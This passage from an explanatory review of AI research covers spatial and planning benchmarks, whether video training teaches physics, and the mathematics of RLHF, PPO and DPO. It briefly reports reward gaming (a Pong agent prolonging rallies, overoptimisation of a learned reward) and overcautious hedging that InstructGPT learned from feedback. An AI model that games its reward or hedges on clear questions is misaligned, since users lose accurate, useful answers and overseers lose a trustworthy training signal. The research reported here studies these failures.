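Symbolic planning does not pass, although it has the largest average lead. At the second-largest size both models scored 8.3 percent, and at two smaller sizes the blank model did better. Images may help with planning only in larger models, or the lead at the largest size may be partly luck. Repeated runs at that size would settle which explanation is right.

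Results for geometry and physical common sense look better when compared by model size than by checkpoint, but the small models exaggerate this. On the physical questions, the smallest models scored 12 percent with images and 24 percent with blanks, when guessing between the two options would give 50 percent. They were evidently failing to give usable answers, so their scores are poor evidence of what they had learned about physics. At the next three sizes up from 128 million, the image models led by less than one point. In geometry, the largest image model scored 70.8 percent at naming shapes, against 60.4 percent with blanks, but it had been behind at the previous checkpoint, and it finished behind on a harder benchmark of lengths, angles and areas.

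The weak result for physical common sense is disappointing for anyone who expects images to supply what text leaves out. It may be weak partly because the questions concern everyday tasks that people often write about. Photographs also leave out some of this knowledge, since they show many shelves holding books but seldom show a shelf giving way.

Nobody has shown why images help with mazes. The model may learn something about space in general, or it may only learn to handle a grid that arrives one row at a time. An image enters the network as rows of patches, so the patch directly below another comes a fixed number of tokens later. A maze laid out in text has much the same structure. Blanks occupy the same positions but give the model nothing to connect between one row and the next. If the second explanation is right, the gain is real transfer, but it has more to do with how data is laid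 out than with the world.

On the spatial benchmarks, the study also compared only the models trained with images and with blanks, not the text-only model. Training on text that describes absent pictures could conceivably harm a model, for example by making it invent details. In that case, part of the image-trained model's lead would come from harm to the blank model. The general benchmarks show no such harm, since the blank model's average was slightly above the text-only model's.

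### Towers and routes

Each of the 491 problems in Blocksworld, the planning benchmark, starts with separate blocks on a table and asks for a particular tower. The model has to write every action, and an answer counts only if all the actions are legal and the tower is complete. Of the two largest models, the image model succeeded in 67 percent of its attempts with three or four blocks, and the blank model in about 50 percent. With five to twelve blocks, the image model succeeded in 16.6 percent and the blank model in 13.0 percent.

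The blank and image models also failed differently. In 1,121 of its 1,964 attempts, the blank model wrote a legal plan that didn't reach the goal, and about three quarters of those plans had too few actions to reach it. The image model wrote such plans only 523 times, but it broke a rule 882 times, compared with 427 for the blank model, often by trying to pick up a block that it had already covered.

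One problem requires building a tower of ten blocks. In its first attempt, the blank model placed the second block from the bottom correctly, then stacked two blocks in the wrong places and stopped. The image model built the whole tower from the bottom up in 18 legal actions and succeeded on all four attempts.

Wu and colleagues think the image model may organise the target arrangement better but still have trouble carrying out the plan. The counts could also arise because the image model writes longer plans, which have a better chance of finishing the tower but more opportunities to break a rule. The researchers could test this by making the blank model continue whenever it stops before the goal.

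A model can also answer a route question correctly despite bad reasoning. One problem describes a grid of objects and asks what a traveller reaches after moving right, down, right, up and left. The image model gave the right answer, but its explanation replaced the move down with another move right and then misplaced several objects.

For eight spatial problems, Wu and colleagues read the first answer from each of their 12 models. Of the 27 correct answers, 13 followed from consistent reasoning and nine contained serious errors. The largest image model got four of the eight problems right and the largest blank model got two, but each reasoned consistently in only two of its correct answers. Eight problems are far too few to rank the models. Still, Vafa and colleagues found the same weakness in networks that gave good taxi directions from an incoherent map, so a few extra points on navigation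 do not show that the image model keeps a better map.

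## Does training on video teach a model how the physical world behaves?

Models trained on video can produce convincing footage of things falling, pouring and colliding, but they are much worse at predicting what happens in a particular real experiment. Results are more encouraging for using video training to help machines choose their actions, although they come from narrow tasks such as planning two seconds of a robot's route.

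### Plausible, correct and useful

Suppose a model is given a picture of a tennis ball rolling towards the edge of a table and generates a video of what happens next. The video is plausible if the ball drops and bounces. *WorldModelBench* (2025) tests for plausibility with five yes-or-no checks: nothing moves without a force, solid objects keep their shape, liquids flow naturally, objects don't pass through each other, and nothing floats. A video in which the ball lands half a metre too far from the table could pass all five.

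To check the prediction, researchers have to know what the ball really did. They also need cases unlike the training data, because a model trained on thousands of videos of similar balls can copy one of them. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when an apple falls in a generated video, it may be unclear whether the model predicted the fall or followed a prompt that described it.

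A prediction is useful if it helps a machine get closer to its goal. A robot can steer around a table without an accurate prediction of the carpet, and a model that renders the carpet realistically may still be wrong about how far the robot will turn. To credit video training with the robot's success, researchers also have to show that the robot does worse without it.

### Inside and outside the training range

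In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, first published in 2024, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) report a well-known early test of whether video generators predict motion correctly. They wrote a simulator in which plain two-dimensional shapes move and collide according to classical mechanics, which gave them unlimited video with a known right answer for every clip. They then trained video generators to predict from a clip's first frames how the shapes would move.

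The video generators predicted motion almost perfectly under conditions that the training data covered. Larger models and more data helped when a test combined familiar elements in new ways, but the generators failed when a test went outside the training range. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitated the closest training example instead of learning general laws.

Suppose every ball in training moves at between 1 and 4 metres per second, and a test ball moves at 6. By the law of inertia, it travels 12 metres in two seconds. A model that imitates the nearest example moves it 8 metres. More clips of balls at 1 to 4 metres per second won't correct this, because imitation already predicts those clips correctly. In matching a test clip to training examples, the models gave most weight to colour, then size, then speed, and least to shape. So if everything blue in training was square,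 a blue ball might gradually turn into a square in the model's prediction.

Kang and colleagues' generators learned only from simulated shapes, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a model trained on millions of real videos. But *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (November 2026) found much the same limit in a simpler setting. It tested whether image generators could draw objects at sizes, positions, rotations and numbers missing from their training data. The generators did well on sizes between those they had trained on, but could go only slightly beyond that range. They were still more accurate than a method that copies the nearest training example at all but one of the sizes outside the range, so "imitation" doesn't quite describe what they do.

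*ViDecide* (2026) has the best counter-evidence. It trained video generators to solve puzzles by drawing the solution as a video. In one of them, Sokoban, a player pushes boxes to marked places. The generators trained on Sokoban puzzles with up to three boxes and were tested on puzzles with four or five. They were also tested on larger boards in a second game. Generators that produce all frames together solved almost none of these test puzzles, but generators that produce one frame after another solved 32 to 51 percent. Further training on their own videos raised this to between 38 and 74 percent.

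The order in which a model generates frames can therefore matter a great deal, and some failures may come from that order rather than from learning from video. However, a five-box puzzle consists of the same pushes as a three-box puzzle, only more of them, so it is more like Kang and colleagues' new combinations, where scale helped, than like a ball moving faster than any in training.

### Generated video compared with real experiments

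Physics-IQ tests whether models correctly predict what real objects will do. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle of the row. They filmed each experiment twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model receives up to the first three seconds, or only the last frame of them, usually with a description that doesn't give away the outcome. It must then generate the remaining five seconds.

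Three of the benchmark's four measures compare where, when and how much movement occurs in the real and generated videos. The simplest is

spatial overlap = area with movement in both videos / area with movement in either video

If movement covers 100 squares in the real video and 80 in the generated one, and 60 squares are in both, the overlap is 60 / 120 = 0.5. The fourth measure compares the pixels directly. Two real recordings of the same experiment never match exactly, and their average overlap was 0.678, so the researchers scaled the combined score so that a second real recording would get 100.

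The best of the eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, yet its videos looked the most real. When Motamed and colleagues asked another AI model to tell the generated video from the real one in each pair, it was right for only 55.6 percent of Sora's videos, barely better than guessing. Across all eight models, they found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores. Eight models are too few to rule one out, but a video can look realistic and still get the physics badly wrong. Given a burning match being lowered into a glass of water, Runway's Gen 3 produced sharp, realistic frames in which a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it.

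The scores also depend on things other than physics. Sora often cut to a new shot although the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and the measures penalise that heavily. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 videos that serve as the right answers. They found that the descriptions of 69 were unclear or wrong, and that 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected both problems, adapted the prompts to each model and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally.

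They then tested six newer models. Grok Imagine Video came first with 34.8, ahead of HunyuanVideo 1.5 with 33.4 and Wan 2.2 with 32.2. These scores can't be compared with VideoPoet's 29.5, since the new formula tends to give higher ones. Only Sora 2 can be compared under the original rules. It scored 42.8 in October 2025, far above anything in the first study, but 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues had only one run from October, so that month's score is uncertain. Better prompts roughly doubled the April score, largely because the camera moved less. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned little about physics, although even the highest score is far below what a second real recording would get.

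The test also counts only one recorded outcome as correct, so a model loses points for a different outcome that is physically possible, and better prompts can't fix this.

### Tasks nobody trained the model to do

Several members of the Physics-IQ team later argued in favour of video models. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and an instruction and examined the video it produced. Veo 3 could outline objects, simulate the use of tools and draw a route through a maze without being trained specifically for these tasks. It solved 78 percent of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14 percent for its predecessor, Veo 2.

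This is impressive evidence that video training produces general abilities, and the improvement between versions was large, but it is weaker evidence about physics. A maze has rules but no masses or forces, and a model that succeeds within ten attempts may still fail on most of them. A language model also rewrote the prompts before Veo received them, so it might have done some of the reasoning. The researchers tested this on the mazes and found that a language model alone could not reliably solve them from the picture.

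Enthusiastic descriptions of such models are common. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says that Veo 3's videos of a basketball bouncing downstairs obey gravity and conserve momentum, but this describes an example rather than reporting a measurement. The survey *World Models* (2026) more cautiously concludes that video generators capture regularities that usually agree with physics, but that nothing forces their output to obey a physical law.

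### Planning a route with predicted images

The navigation experiments in *Beyond Language Modeling* test whether video helps with action. The data comes from robots that drove around with a camera, and the model predicts the next view from the latest frames and a movement. To plan a route to a place shown in a photograph, the program uses these predictions as follows:

1. It draws 120 random sequences of eight movements, each covering two seconds.
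2. For every sequence, the model predicts the eight images that the camera would record.
3. The program compares the last predicted image with the photograph, using a measure of how different two images look to a vision network.
4. It averages the movements of the five best sequences, and the result is the plan.

This is slow because one round takes 960 predicted images. At the paper's usual 25 runs of the network per image, that is 24,000 runs for two seconds of driving.

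The researchers compared each plan with the route the robot took. Absolute trajectory error measures how far the planned positions are from the real ones. Relative pose error compares the individual movements, including turns. If a plan starts with a sideways slip of 10 centimetres and then matches the robot's movements exactly, all its later positions are wrong by 10 centimetres, but only one of its movements is wrong.

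The baseline model was trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data. Adding another 50 billion tokens of navigation data reduced both errors moderately. Adding 50 billion tokens of general video instead reduced them more than any other addition did. Captioned images and even plain text also helped.

If video helps by teaching how scenes change, it is puzzling that text helps too. Repetition may be part of the explanation. At 256 tokens per image, 50 billion tokens correspond to nearly 200 million frames, or more than 13,000 hours at the planner's four frames a second. The robot datasets are probably much smaller, so a second 50 billion tokens of robot data would mostly have repeated old footage, and almost any new data might have been better. Still, video helped more than the other new data, which is good evidence that it contributed something the other data did not.

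In a second experiment, the researchers kept the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of robot navigation data from 0.1 to 25 percent. Performance levelled off at about 1 percent, or 2 billion tokens. They conclude that the ability comes mostly from general training and needs only a little navigation data. But the rest of the mixture also included video clips with AI-written descriptions of the action, of which the researchers had about 12 million. The total share of data connecting actions with their results was therefore higher than 1 percent.

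The task is also fairly simple. The camera moves and the scene mostly stays still, so the model needs to predict how a view changes with position, but not what happens when something breaks or tips over. The test routes come from a dataset that the paper also lists among its training sources. The researchers only compared the plans with recordings, and no robot drove them. The paper also shows the model following commands such as "get out of the shadow!", which were not among the robot's actions, but it gives only selected examples and no success rate.

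### Robot arms

V-JEPA 2 did better, because its plans moved real robots. Assran and colleagues trained its video encoder on internet video, then froze it and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. This network predicts the encoder's next vectors from the current ones and the arm's movement. The planner works much like the one for navigation, but it compares vectors instead of images.

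The team tried the system on arms in two laboratories where it had collected no training data. The arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. People helped by supplying pictures of the intermediate steps and the goal. Features learned from video can therefore support real actions after training on little robot data. Finding out how much of the success is due to internet video would take a comparison with the same predictor on an encoder that had never learned from video.

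Companies now claim much more. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) presents a model that generates video in real time in response to robot commands. The company says its video pretraining helps robots generalise and learn from less data, and that developers can test robot software in the model instead of on a physical robot. The announcement gives no measurements to support these claims. Testing robots in a simulated world would also require correct predictions of unusual events, such as a dropped glass, and Physics-IQ finds that video generators are weak in these cases.

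### Questions about states and actions

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WOVEN*, treat world modelling as one ability that researchers can measure and train separately. They start from the transition at the heart of any world model: a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Whoever knows two of these should be able to infer the third. With a cup at the edge of a table, the questions might be:

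- Someone pushes the cup. Which picture shows the result? This asks for p(s′ | s, a).
- Here is the scene before and after. What did the person do? This asks for p(a | s, s′).
- Here is the result of the push. What would the scene look like if the person had lifted the cup instead?
- In what order did these frames occur?

Real footage almost never shows what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Fan and colleagues therefore used the video generator Wan 2.2 to produce several futures from the same first image, and turned them into 36,076 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Wan 2.2 scored only 32.2 on Physics-IQ Verified, but people agreed with the answer key 92.3 percent of the time. Choosing between four clearly different outcomes also requires far less precision than matching a recording, which is what Physics-IQ Verified tests.

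The best of 38 models, GPT-5.4, got 65.8 percent right. It did fairly well at predicting the result of an action (83.8 percent), but scored 27.0 percent, hardly better than guessing, at identifying the frames directly before and after a given frame. A Chinese news account, 机器之心's *世界建模是跨任务可复用的独立能力吗？* (2026), adds that two video-trained models, V-JEPA 2 and a video generator, scored at most 47.7 percent when tested without modification. Neither was built to answer such questions, so these scores may underestimate what they had learned.

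Training on the 22,728 questions raised the score of a small model with 3 billion parameters from 26.4 to 89.3 percent. The model also scored 88.2 percent on restaurants and beaches, which the training questions didn't include. Fan and colleagues take this as proof that the ability can be learned, but one of their own tests casts doubt on how much the model learned. They changed the starting scene but not the action, to catch models that know only what an action typically does. When they moved objects around, the trained model got 35.0 percent right, compared with 62.7 percent for GPT-5.4, which didn't have this training, and 97.3 percent for people. The small model had apparently learned much more about the usual results of actions than about how those results depend on the scene.

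The researchers also tested whether the training carries over to other tasks. Training on all the questions improved 12 of 26 outside benchmarks by more than 2 percentage points. The headline figure of 22 comes from training on 11 smaller sets separately, then choosing the best one for each benchmark. Choosing from 11 results would make some improvements appear by luck, although the researchers repeated some of the training to check for this.

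Two controls make the transfer more credible. In one, the researchers trained on questions in the same format but with false rules, such as that turning left brings objects on the right into view. According to 机器之心, the model learned these rules well, and none of the outside benchmarks improved. In the other, they chose the training questions in advance and tested on seven new benchmarks, with eight training runs for each mixture. Accuracy on questions about people's and robots' actions rose from 31.1 to 37.9 percent. On questions about physical events without an actor, it rose only from 70.3 to 71.0 percent, and a mixture chosen for such events reached 71.5. So there is real transfer, but it is much smaller than the largest gain of 27.3 points, and there is hardly any for ordinary physics.

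The training used only about seven hours of generated video, but on one spatial benchmark it improved the base model more than 125,000 hours of real video had improved the same model in an earlier project, Orca. This is weaker evidence against training on video than it seems, because Wan 2.2 had to learn from a large body of video before it could generate those seven hours. The questions may be an efficient way to pass on what a video model has already learned.

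### What passive video leaves out

A network that learns from unlabelled video predicts what usually comes next. A robot needs to know what comes next if it does a particular thing. The two are related by

p(next | now) = Σ p(action | now) × p(next | now, action)

where the sum runs over all possible actions. Video trains the left side, while a planner needs the last factor on the right. Suppose half the cars at a junction turn left. A network can learn this split from traffic footage without learning which movement of the steering wheel produces which turn. For a robot the gap is wider still, because its motor commands don't appear in internet video at all.

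A small amount of labelled data is a good solution to this problem. If a network can already predict both turns, it only has to learn which command goes with each turn. That is probably why 62 hours of robot data were enough for V-JEPA 2, and why 1 percent was enough for navigation.

Labels don't solve a second problem, which is that people choose their actions for reasons the camera may not record. Imagine 100 identical-looking boxes, half of them too heavy to move. Workers know which are which and push only the light ones. In the footage, every box that someone pushes moves:

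p(moves | a worker pushes) = 1

A robot that picks a box at random and pushes it will succeed only half the time. Adding the label "push" to every clip doesn't correct the mistake, and neither does more footage of the same workers. Twenty random pushes by the robot would expose it. So a little action data is enough if the robot tries things that people avoid. Recordings of a person steering the robot may have the same bias as the original video.

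Motamed and colleagues also discussed this difficulty with cause and correlation, but were optimistic that predicting future frames could lead to a much better understanding of physics. They left open whether interaction is necessary, and *World Models* still listed the question as open in 2026.

In WOVEN, the model learned something about actions just by watching others perform them. Training on most of the sets of videos with actions raised its accuracy on a benchmark about actions and their results, while training on physical events without an actor, such as something falling by itself, lowered it by 10.2 points. Because the model only watched in every case, this difference doesn't show whether taking part would help it learn more. To settle that, researchers would have to keep the robot data fixed, vary the amount of video, and test the robot on actions that people in the videos rarely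 take.

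## How does human feedback training change what a model outputs?

Training on human feedback makes a model more likely to give the outputs that people prefer. People compare its outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning uses those predictions as a reward. In an idealised version of the procedure, a short formula gives the probability of every output after training.

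### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how good each attempt was. It is hard to write a formula for the quality of a backflip, but people can easily tell which of two backflips is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons to train simulated robots. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. A network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a hopping robot could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time.

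The learned reward makes training from human feedback practical, because training takes far too many attempts for a person to judge them all. In these experiments, people judged less than 1 percent of what the robots did. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

Feedback also has to continue during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing the Atari game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on forever. The reward was based on comparisons of early, clumsy play, so it was a poor guide once the play changed.

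Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied human feedback training to summaries of Reddit posts. They wanted to fix a weakness of training on human-written summaries, where the loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym. Their dataset contains 64,832 comparisons between summaries. People preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the ones the posters wrote themselves 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only on the posters' summaries, the figure was 43 percent. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, and at 6.7 billion parameters the extra length explained about a third of the difference in preference between the two kinds of training.

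### Three training steps

Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-3 and to prompts of many kinds, mostly from OpenAI's customers. They hired about 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict these demonstrations token by token. This dataset covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings.
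3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts without human judges. The reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 rankings contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. About 40 people could produce that many, which gives some idea of what Sutskever meant by a modest number of human interactions.

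The first step teaches the model to answer questions instead of continuing them, but it also teaches it to imitate the contractors' answers, including the weaker ones. In the second step, the contractors only have to recognise a good answer, so they can reward answers better than any they would have written.

### Turning rankings into a score

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Instead of a probability for every token, it produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. The usual way to connect these numbers to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

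P(y<sub>1</sub> preferred to y<sub>2</sub>) = σ(r(x, y<sub>1</sub>) − r(x, y<sub>2</sub>)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−d</sup>)

The function σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead in reward raises an answer's chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead to about 88 percent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

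For each pair, with y<sub>w</sub> as the preferred answer and y<sub>l</sub> as the other, the training program reduces

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y<sub>w</sub>) − r(x, y<sub>l</sub>))

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that the contractors' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

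In one set of tests, a reward model predicted 72.4 percent of the choices of contractors whose rankings it had learned from, and 69.6 percent of the choices of other contractors. Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, so the reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's opinion would have. Its score is only a prediction of judgements on which people often disagree.

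### Reward minus a penalty

In the third step, the model writes an answer and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares this score with the one predicted for that prompt. If the score is higher than predicted, PPO makes the answer's tokens slightly more probable, and if it is lower, slightly less probable.

If the reward were all that counted, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. To discourage this, researchers subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model, which is usually the model as it was after the demonstrations:

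objective = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>) = average of ln( π(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. Both averages are over answers from the model in training. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

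Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety, since without it the model might produce only one kind of answer. It also keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model learned to predict people's choices. When outputs differ too much from those, the learned reward can keep rising while the quality people want falls, a problem called overoptimisation.

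### Where the probabilities end up

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y) )

To find the best probabilities, multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that they add up to 1:

π\*(y) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π<sub>ref</sub>(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Solving this definition for the reward shows why no other probabilities do better:

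r(y) = β ln( π\*(y) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y) ) + β ln Z

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective makes π<sub>ref</sub> cancel, which leaves

J = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π\*(y) ) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. J is therefore highest when π equals π\*.

Suppose someone asks whether people use only a tenth of their brains, and the model has three possible answers. With β = 1, the calculation is:

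| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the myth | 0.6 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Claims that nobody knows | 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Corrects the myth | 0.1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The products add up to 1.26, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The correct answer goes from least likely to most likely, but the model still repeats the myth 18 percent of the time. Always giving the correct answer would give a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The probabilities in the table give an average reward of 1.00 and a penalty of 0.77, for a total of 0.23.

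A smaller β makes it cheaper to depart from the reference model:

| β | Repeats the myth | Claims that nobody knows | Corrects the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The formula amplifies the reward model's mistakes equally. If the reward model had given the myth 2 points and the correction −1, a β of 0.25 would have made the model repeat the myth almost every time. Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward.

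Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02. At that value, two extra points of reward multiply an answer's odds against another answer by e<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>43</sup>. This is less drastic than it sounds, because any particular long answer is extremely improbable before training. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10<sup>−30</sup>. Training also stopped after 256,000 answers, whether or not the model had reached the optimum, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. When the team tested different values, contractors gave the best ratings at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ratings with no penalty or a β of 2.

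### Direct preference optimisation

The optimum also makes it possible to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. In Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the starting point is the equation above that expresses the reward in terms of the model's probabilities. It contains Z, which nobody can calculate for a real model because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on the two models' probabilities:

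loss = −ln σ( β ln( π(y<sub>w</sub> | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>w</sub> | x) ) − β ln( π(y<sub>l</sub> | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>l</sub> | x) ) )

The worked example shows that this recovers the reward. With β = 1, training multiplied the correct answer's probability by 5.87 and the myth's by 0.29. The logarithms of these factors are 1.77 and −1.23, which differ by 3, the same as the difference between the two rewards.

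Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts with the model identical to the reference model, so every pair of answers has a loss of 0.69. Each adjustment raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight, and in experiments, a version without this weighting could ruin the model's output. DPO needs only the existing comparisons, whereas PPO has to generate new answers throughout training.

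PPO and DPO lead to the same optimum in theory if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and there is enough data, but their results can differ in practice. During PPO training, the model may produce kinds of answers that nobody has compared, and the reward model still has to score them. DPO avoids this problem by not scoring new answers during training, so it gets no feedback on the ones its own updates have made likely.

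Rafailov and colleagues report good results for DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58 percent of the time. These results aren't strong evidence that DPO beats a well-tuned PPO in general. For dialogue, the researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to outperform its base model, so they used another method as a stand-in for PPO. DPO's simplicity is a more convincing advantage. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also emphasises this simplicity, along with greater stability.

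Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often use "RLHF" loosely for several overlapping methods, although strictly it is only one kind of preference training and DPO is another.

### What people preferred about InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They tested them on prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data, and contractors judged the answers. These are the results for the largest model:

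| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained on demonstrations only | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |

The comparison with the model trained only on demonstrations best shows the effect of human comparisons and reinforcement learning, which added a lot to what demonstrations had achieved. The result for FLAN shows that training on instructions isn't enough if they differ from what users ask. Many public tasks have short answers that a program can check, while more than half of the customers' prompts called for brainstorming or free writing.

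Contractors also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is good evidence that GPT-3's weakness on these prompts was largely in its behaviour, because the small model can hardly have held more information. The preference doesn't show that the small model was more reliable. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit falsehoods from models, its answers were true 29.7 percent of the time in the standard format, slightly less often than those of a GPT-3 of the same size (31.2 percent). The largest InstructGPT scored 71.2 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for the largest GPT-3.

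The researchers checked two ways the test might have favoured InstructGPT. Contractors who hadn't produced any of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. The results were also similar on prompts that customers wrote for GPT-3. But all the judges came from the same hiring platforms, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what other people would prefer.

Human feedback training mostly made InstructGPT better at following instructions. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the given text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT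 was much more toxic.

Some new faults probably came from the feedback. InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The pumpkin would almost certainly explode, but InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately, and listed several factors and possible outcomes. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain things, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

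### Losses on other tasks

The same training made the model worse on several standard tests. The table shows the 175-billion-parameter models' scores when the prompt contained no examples. The last column shows InstructGPT, for which the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | With reinforcement learning | With pretraining text mixed in |
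|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered much of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, and put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It hardly helped on DROP, where the model trained only on demonstrations had already done badly. But with worked examples in the prompt, the demonstration-only model scored 35.9 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.3, so it had not lost the underlying ability. Some of these losses are therefore changes in how a model responds to a question without worked examples.

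Strengthening the KL penalty did not fully restore the smallest model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, even with β raised to 2, 100 times its usual value. This is probably because the penalty measures only changes in the model's outputs on the prompts used in training. If customers seldom ask for translations, a change in how the model translates adds almost nothing to the penalty. The pretraining text covers far more kinds of writing, so training on it too preserves more of the model's earlier abilities.

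### Rewards from other sources

The derivation of the optimum doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so it also applies when no person compares outputs. Suppose a program gives 1 point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model is right 10 percent of the time. With β = 0.25, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, and the model at the optimum is right 86 percent of the time.

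*Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) credits DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with showing how effective such automatic checks can be. But according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length, and a correctness check doesn't determine how much each should count.

For tasks without a checkable answer, AI feedback is the most direct replacement for human comparisons. A language model chooses between two answers, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reports that this can match human feedback on summarising and dialogue at much lower cost. It also reports that AI feedback inherits many of human feedback's problems, and describes research on using a few careful human judgements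 to correct many biased AI ones.

People still have to tell the AI judge what to look for, and they often do so in a written specification. In an early version from 2022, which Rafailov and colleagues mention, people wrote a short set of criteria and a language model labelled the comparisons. Many developers now use a rubric, a list of separate criteria for the answer to a particular prompt. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and *Beyond Score Prediction* gives the usual formula for the reward:

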